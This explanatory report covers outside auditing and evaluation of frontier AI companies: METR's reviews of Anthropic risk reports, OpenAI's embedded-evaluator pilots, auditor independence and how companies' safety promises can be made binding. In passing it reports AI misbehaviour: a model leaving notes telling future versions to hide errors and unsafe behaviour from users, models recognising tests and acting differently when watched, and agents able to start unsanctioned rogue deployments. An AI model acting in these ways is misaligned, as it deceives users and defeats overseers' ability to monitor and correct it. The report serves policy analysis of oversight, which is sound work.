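At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if people invested heavily in the necessary research. AAL-4 would borrow from arms control, where each side must consider that the other may be cheating.

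The signatories of the White House Accord have not chosen an audit level. If they hire auditors at the end of December 2026, an AAL-2 audit almost certainly could not be finished before spring 2027.

Some outside tests in 2026 were shorter than even AAL-1 normally requires. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but then received four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

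### One completed review

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, including one in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a review published on 8 May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. METR was reviewing the company's argument, which is a more limited exercise than an audit in which the assessor builds an independent case.

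In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress in AI or weapons so much that no one could manage the dangers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only that part of the report.

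#### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its report, some results from monitoring whether AI was accelerating its research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also used its own measurements of how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, and material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have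 had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent.

Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) explains in its summary that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

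#### What METR concluded

METR found other weaknesses in the survey. Anthropic had told employees that their answers would help it decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and had introduced the key question by referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, based on its earlier experiments with software developers.

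Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's larger objection was that full automation might not be necessary. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone.

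If METR had received the same report a day before launch, it would not have had that evidence from public use, which was one of its main reasons for agreeing. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not been good enough.

#### What METR could not check

METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it could not judge for itself whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it expected a model to automate AI research first. METR thought this was likely but lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to investigate it properly. It also did not review the sections of the Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons.

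The correction stage went much as Brundage and colleagues recommend. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then finished two versions of the review. In the first, it assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. In the second, it anticipated Anthropic's corrections and removed its complaint about the miscounted answer from the main findings, but still described the error in an appendix. METR advises people to read the first. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviews appeared without redactions.

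The review took about nine weeks from the day METR received the supporting material. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the conclusions did not apply. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models up to mid-July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on that document, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

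### Why it is hard to say what counts as failing

METR did not give Anthropic an overall pass or fail in its review, and Anthropic's policy does not require reviewers to give one. If failing means that the reviewer showed the model to be dangerous, Anthropic clearly passed, but if the company had to show that the model was safe, the February report, taken on its own, arguably failed.

The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which happens often. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But good scores are only weak evidence of danger, as Karnofsky had pointed out.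 Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

In those cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is a sensible way to handle doubt when the safeguards are not too burdensome. Applying the same rule to withholding would be much harder, because a company might have to hold back a model for as long as nobody could settle the question.

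An audit could put the burden of proof on the company, which would fail unless it made a convincing case for safety. Anthropic takes this approach in its industry-wide recommendations, which call for a "strong argument" at each threshold. But it concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. A shared rule of this kind would therefore need someone other than the company to judge the argument.

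Sometimes an assessor finds something worrying but has no threshold to compare it with. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR had set out to describe the risk across the industry, not to certify companies, so no company failed an audit, though a layperson might well call the finding a failure. METR had also let each company withdraw silently before that company approved the use of its private information.

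Tests can also mislead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR mainly disagreed about whether the model had recognised Anthropic's tests as tests. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without studying this question in depth, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide bad goals from such an assessment. It again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

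By September 2026, some people in the field were more worried. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models had become so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of many interacting AI agents, because more things can affect the result.

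Evaluations still have some value. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence available about safety, but that it is hard to know at any given time whether they are sufficient.

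### What mistakes would cost

Even if everyone agreed on what failing means, auditors would still make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of models are dangerous, and that auditors catch 70 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 10 percent of the safe ones. If they examined 1,000 models, they would fail 35 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and pass 15 dangerous ones.

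| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the audit | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Pass the audit | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 870 models that pass, 15 are dangerous, or about 1.7 percent, which is well below the 5 percent among all models. But of the 130 models that fail, 95 are safe, so about 73 percent of the failures are false alarms. Safe models are 19 times as common as dangerous ones, so the small share of safe models that fail outnumbers the large share of dangerous models that fail.

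Now suppose the companies have promised to withhold any model that fails, and each failure delays a release by three months. They would stop 35 dangerous models and delay safe ones by a total of 285 months, or about eight months for every dangerous model stopped. If a dangerous model could help someone cause a pandemic, that delay is well worth accepting. But the delay hurts the company, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Its managers would also know that any given failure was probably a false alarm. They could argue in good faith for releasing the model, though in about a quarter of cases it would be dangerous.

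Companies could ask for a second audit of every model that fails, and withhold only those that fail twice. If the second auditor had the same error rates and the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 safe models would fail both times, along with about 25 dangerous ones. False alarms would drop to about 28 percent of the models withheld, but the companies would release about 26 dangerous models instead of 15. The drop in false alarms might also be smaller. If the first auditor failed a safe model by reading a vague threshold strictly, a second auditor who read it the same way would fail the model again.

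These figures depend heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If models became more capable and 30 percent of them were dangerous, with error rates unchanged from the original example, only a quarter of the failures would be false alarms. A company would then have much less excuse for releasing a model that failed. But one in eight models that passed would also be dangerous, so a promise to withhold only the failures would protect the public much less.

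## Can auditors chosen by the companies be independent?

Those error rates cover only honest mistakes. An auditor who hopes to work for the company again has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $2 million (0.4 × $5 million). A lenient report is risky too, because someone may later show that it was wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance of that happening, and it would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, the expected cost is $500,000, so the auditor does better financially by being lenient.

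If companies rehire lenient auditors and drop the others, the lenient ones will end up doing most of the audits, even if none of them is corrupt.

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up to get it. METR took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research. The two groups stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

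### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company can no longer choose or pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The state required these factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each factory hired and paid its own.

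The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system. For the other 233, they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a common fund.
3. They sent other teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about a fifth of them.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

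Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true share was 59 percent. The auditors therefore missed at least 88 percent of the violators. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, where a dishonest auditor would be likely to put an invented number.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters.

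In the example above, random assignment and the common fund would remove most of the $2 million cost of a damning report, and repeat measurements would make a lenient one riskier. But Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them for high readings, which is presumably why more truthful reports led to cleaner air. The AI companies' voluntary arrangements have no such regulator.

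### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test safeguards and assess whether models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic says it is paying for the work directly because the work is important and urgent (CNBC, 2026). It conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". This would be similar to the common fund in Gujarat.

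The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's business ties to AI companies. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture's consultants help other companies adopt Claude, so if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it could hurt its parent's sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

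Also in September, a group of evaluators published an open letter on the minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Faculty does not seem to meet that condition, unless it is treated as separate from its parent, Accenture. Accountants face a stricter rule in the United States, where the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. In Faculty's favour, Accenture could easily survive the loss of an audit fee, while a small evaluator might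 not.

Some evaluators accept no payment from the companies. METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, is working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, devices and workspace. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. Anthropic has also been discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would use their own funds.

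AI auditing therefore has some money from other sources, but no common fund. Each nonprofit must find its own donors, who can lose interest. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence alone would not be enough, because an auditor must also be able to publish an unfavourable report without losing its business.

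### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic chose Faculty, and OpenAI chose the four organisations it announced on 16 November. OpenAI had already worked with two of the four, METR and Apollo Research, which it listed among the external testers of its models in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

The table sets out the four assignments, based on OpenAI's and the evaluators' announcements.

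| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
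| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Copies of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

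Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI also plans a second METR assessment, which would cover the monitoring systems, but in November it had only a preliminary agreement for this.

These are capable organisations, and a company that wanted an easy audit could have found less demanding ones. But Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an audit, as thezvi remarks. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down.

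OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models. But the same power would let it reject a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell its real reason.

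No third party assigns evaluators to AI companies. The policy nonprofit Fathom has proposed that governments license independent verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep AI companies' favour. Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors, but the most lenient would still have an advantage if companies could choose among the licensed ones.

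Random assignment would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, where one auditor could measure a factory's smoke about as well as another. AI evaluators have different skills, and a random draw might send biology specialists to examine a model's internal workings. A public body could instead choose from several suitable evaluators and rotate them.

### What they may see

Apollo's pilot is the most ambitious of the four at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI had already reported a worrying example from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users,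 according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

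Altman had pledged in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can ask a colleague on another team what went wrong last week, but Apollo's researchers can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. They can suggest names, but if anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in first. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, says none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she questions whether evaluators under such restrictions are like employees.

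OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That rule is useful, but evidence of a dangerous training method could easily be both unfavourable and a trade secret, in which case OpenAI could still withhold it.

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In thezvi's view, an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four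 is doing that.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. It also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This claim is reasonable, because the Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's controls work, and part of Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. But the Accord does not require employee-level access, so OpenAI can be keeping that commitment while falling short of the one Altman made in September.

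#### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date by computing power.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had the training run, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused,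 so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access is.

If Meinke is right, the restriction matters a lot, because three of Apollo's four claims are that something did not or does not happen. A single clear case of subversion would disprove such a claim, and Apollo might find one in a small part of the training. But if it finds nothing there, the model could still have learned to deceive at another stage. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

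In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo thinks meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but it accepted the narrower pilot as a first step.

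#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputed the former employees' account and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators.

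Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between the two accounts. Both could be partly right, since an employee may have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, Apollo could learn very little from interviews even when it has permission to conduct them.

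Balesni also said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. When OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Both men have reason to be critical of a company that fired them, but the limits described in Transluce's and Apollo's own announcements support their view that the pilots do not provide employee-level access.

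### What they may publish

Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that the evaluators' staff might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

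Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Anthropic pays Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, and can also stop it from publishing if Faculty counts as a new firm.

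OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions. Apollo has published its terms, under which it will write two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

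The rule for conversations is stricter. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo established it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true claim out of the report if the only evidence is what someone said. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

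Transluce faces a firmer restriction, since it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in involved OpenAI's internal agents, so this rule could keep the public from learning about the sort of model that caused it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them. It has also promised to publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused.

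Redactions have not always weakened reports much. METR said that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions from its early 2026 report on rogue deployments. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Readers have to take the auditors' word for this. Changes of emphasis are also hard for outsiders to judge, since a report can keep all its facts and still become less alarming.

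Companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks of trade secrets less likely, but it could also make evaluators less independent, because an evaluator with only one company to study would have more to lose by offending it. The evaluator would also be less able to notice that one company's safeguards were much worse than another's.

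### Who checks the evaluators

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have arranged for anyone to repeat a sample of an evaluator's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. OpenAI may have created a partial check by accident, because METR and Apollo both seem to be studying its largest reinforcement learning run, though with different questions. If Apollo concluded that the run did not encourage subversion, and METR found examples of it in the transcripts, readers would know that something was wrong.

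A deliberate system of checks would be easiest to set up for tests that someone else can repeat. A second team could put the same questions to the same saved copy of a model and compare the scores. But much of an evaluator's work depends on judgement, and two honest researchers may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was being deceptive or was confused. Adapting the accuracy bonus from Gujarat by paying researchers more when they agree might teach them to guess each other's answers.

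Checks would also require time and access that the first evaluators often lack. After the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. A second team could look for mistakes in that analysis only if OpenAI let it see the transcripts.

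## What could make a public promise hard to reverse?

A damning audit will keep a dangerous model off the market only if the company's promise to withhold it is still in force when the report arrives. By then its managers know what they lose by keeping the promise, and they may sincerely believe the danger is smaller than they once thought. They can therefore want to escape a promise three years after making it, even if they were honest both times.

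A commitment device is an arrangement that someone makes in advance to rule out, or penalise, a choice they expect to tempt them later. A person who hands a friend their car keys before a party is using one. An AI company that wants to bind itself in this way has to find someone who can enforce its promise and will refuse to release the company from it.

### Tying one's own hands

People who promise to act against their own later interest have trouble getting others to believe them. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the example of a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he simply announces that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more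 than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and gives in, so the buyer gains by having made some of his own options worse.

An AI company could make its promise harder to reverse by placing $1 billion with a trustee, who would give it away if the company released a model that had failed an audit. None of the joint commitments contains a penalty like this.

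Schelling pointed out that the seller could undo even the buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party might well accept, because the bet pays nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000. So the strength of a commitment depends on who can release you from it and what they want. Schelling thought that betting with many people would help, since the seller would have to reach a deal with all of them. A promise to the public is like a bet with a very large number of people that nobody has the authority to cancel on their behalf, except that nobody can collect any money if the promise is broken.

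A company that makes a public promise stakes its reputation on keeping it. Schelling called this a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but it works only if the audience knows both what the company promised and what it did. If a company promises not to use a dangerous model and then uses it only in its own offices, hardly anyone can see that it broke the promise, so it has staked very little. Schelling borrowed a comparison from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who likened this sort of protection to the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop. The glass would barely slow a burglar down, but breaking it makes a lot of noise.

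In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can show that it means what it says. A leader can tie her hands by doing something that will leave her worse off if she later backs down, such as promising voters that she will defend an ally. She can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. That money is gone whatever she does next, so spending it shows how much she cares but does not increase the penalty for backing down. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

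In AI, too, it is easy to confuse spending money on safety with making a promise that is hard to break. A company that spends $100 million protecting its model weights shows that it takes theft seriously, but the spending does not stop it from releasing a dangerous model next year. A public promise costs almost nothing to make and hurts the company only if it breaks the promise. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands with such promises, although this carries a greater risk of war because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight.

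Leaders in the model also never bluff, meaning they never create these costs and then back down when challenged. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to do so. An AI company may back down without having bluffed, because it makes its promise before it knows what is at stake, unlike a leader in a crisis.

### Who would make a reversal costly?

The public is the most obvious audience for a promise. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford wrote that companies take the threat to their reputations seriously, but that this threat depends on governments and the public paying attention. Otherwise, a company can withdraw and suffer little for it.

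Some promises attract public attention more easily than others. Most people can understand that a company said it would not build weapons and now will, but far fewer will notice that it has raised a threshold in an appendix. Similarly, Schelling argued that a union bargaining over wages can hardly stand firm on $2.07½ an hour, because nobody can see why $2.02¼ would be a betrayal. It does better to stake its reputation on a principle such as profit sharing. By the same reasoning, the public can police "no release without an outside review" more easily than "no release if the annual risk exceeds a certain percentage".

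Repeating a promise probably also makes it harder to reverse. In the model in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation goes on. A chief executive who has repeated a promise to legislators, reporters and new staff for three years has more to explain after breaking it than one whose company published it once.

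**Employees and recruits** see much more of a company than the public does. They can resign, refuse to join or tell outsiders what happened, and the best researchers may be hard to replace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 commentary on Anthropic's change of policy, thezvi writes that people had made major life decisions on the understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy bound it to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

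But employees often own shares. Habryka also says that the senior employees he has in mind are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Someone in that position has a strong reason to favor a reversal that keeps the company competitive. Employees may also sincerely agree with the reversal after seeing how the old promise worked in practice, and few will quit over a change they agree with.

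**Investors and customers** have weaker reasons to object. Karnofsky supposed in his minefield essay that a company would put off investors by refusing to make such promises. That may be true of investors who worry about a scandal or who chose the company for its mission, but others will be pleased to see a profitable model released sooner. A bank that buys a model will want to know whether it leaks account details. But if the model makes a pandemic more likely, the bank suffers no more than other AI companies' customers, so it has little reason to switch. A large customer could demand to see audit reports before renewing its contract, but mainly to protect itself.

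**Procedures and budgets** can make a promise hard to reverse even when no outsider is watching. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has described how this worked with the filters that stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models used the same filters. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report on safeguards.

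The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military mobilisation both sinks costs, because the money spent can't be recovered, and ties hands, because it makes backing down less attractive. Safeguards may work in a similar way. Once a company has paid for filters and trained people to run them, keeping them costs less than adopting them did, so the company gains less by dropping them. This protects a promise to maintain safeguards better than it protects a promise to withhold a model, because withholding a model doesn't require a dedicated staff.

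**A board or trust** with the power to refuse can prevent a reversal, not just discourage it. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer sends an agent whom the directors have authorised to pay at most $16,000. The seller must accept this limit because the directors cannot meet again for several months. A company's board can usually meet by video the same afternoon, and its members may want the same things as the managers. To be a real obstacle, a trust would need a veto, trustees with no money at stake, and access to the facts before a decision is made. Anthropic's board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to its policy but does not need its consent. thezvi has little confidence in the trust because of its members and Anthropic's past actions, though he would rather have it than not.

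Managers might welcome the trust's veto. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. An instructor who cannot change a grade has less to fear from an angry student. Similarly, a chief executive could tell impatient investors that the trust had refused and the company could do nothing more.

**Rivals** can respond to a broken promise by dropping their own. If two companies have both promised to wait for audits, each knows that if it stops waiting, the other may too, and it may lose whatever extra time the other's caution gave it. This works only if they can check on each other. They can see each other's releases, but usually not the models a rival keeps for internal use. A rival that never made the promise can't retaliate by dropping it.

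### The cheapest way out

A company can breach a promise by acting against it while leaving it on its website, or reverse it openly by publishing a new policy without it. The expected loss from a breach is the chance that someone proves it multiplied by what the company would then lose. An open reversal needs no proof, so the company faces whatever penalty the audiences above impose when it is open about the change.

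A company that looks only at these costs will keep its promise if the gain from dropping it is smaller than the cost of the cheapest way out:

gain < the smaller of (chance of proof × loss if proved) and (cost of open reversal)

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by dropping a promise (all figures here are invented). If it breached the promise, outsiders would have a 60 percent chance of proving it, which would cost the company $20 million, so the expected cost is $12 million. Openly reversing the promise would cost $6 million. The company would lose $2 million on average from a breach but gain $4 million from a reversal, so it reverses. The table shows what happens when some of these numbers change.

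| Situation | Gain from dropping the promise | Expected cost of breach | Cost of open reversal | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 12 | 6 | Reverses openly |
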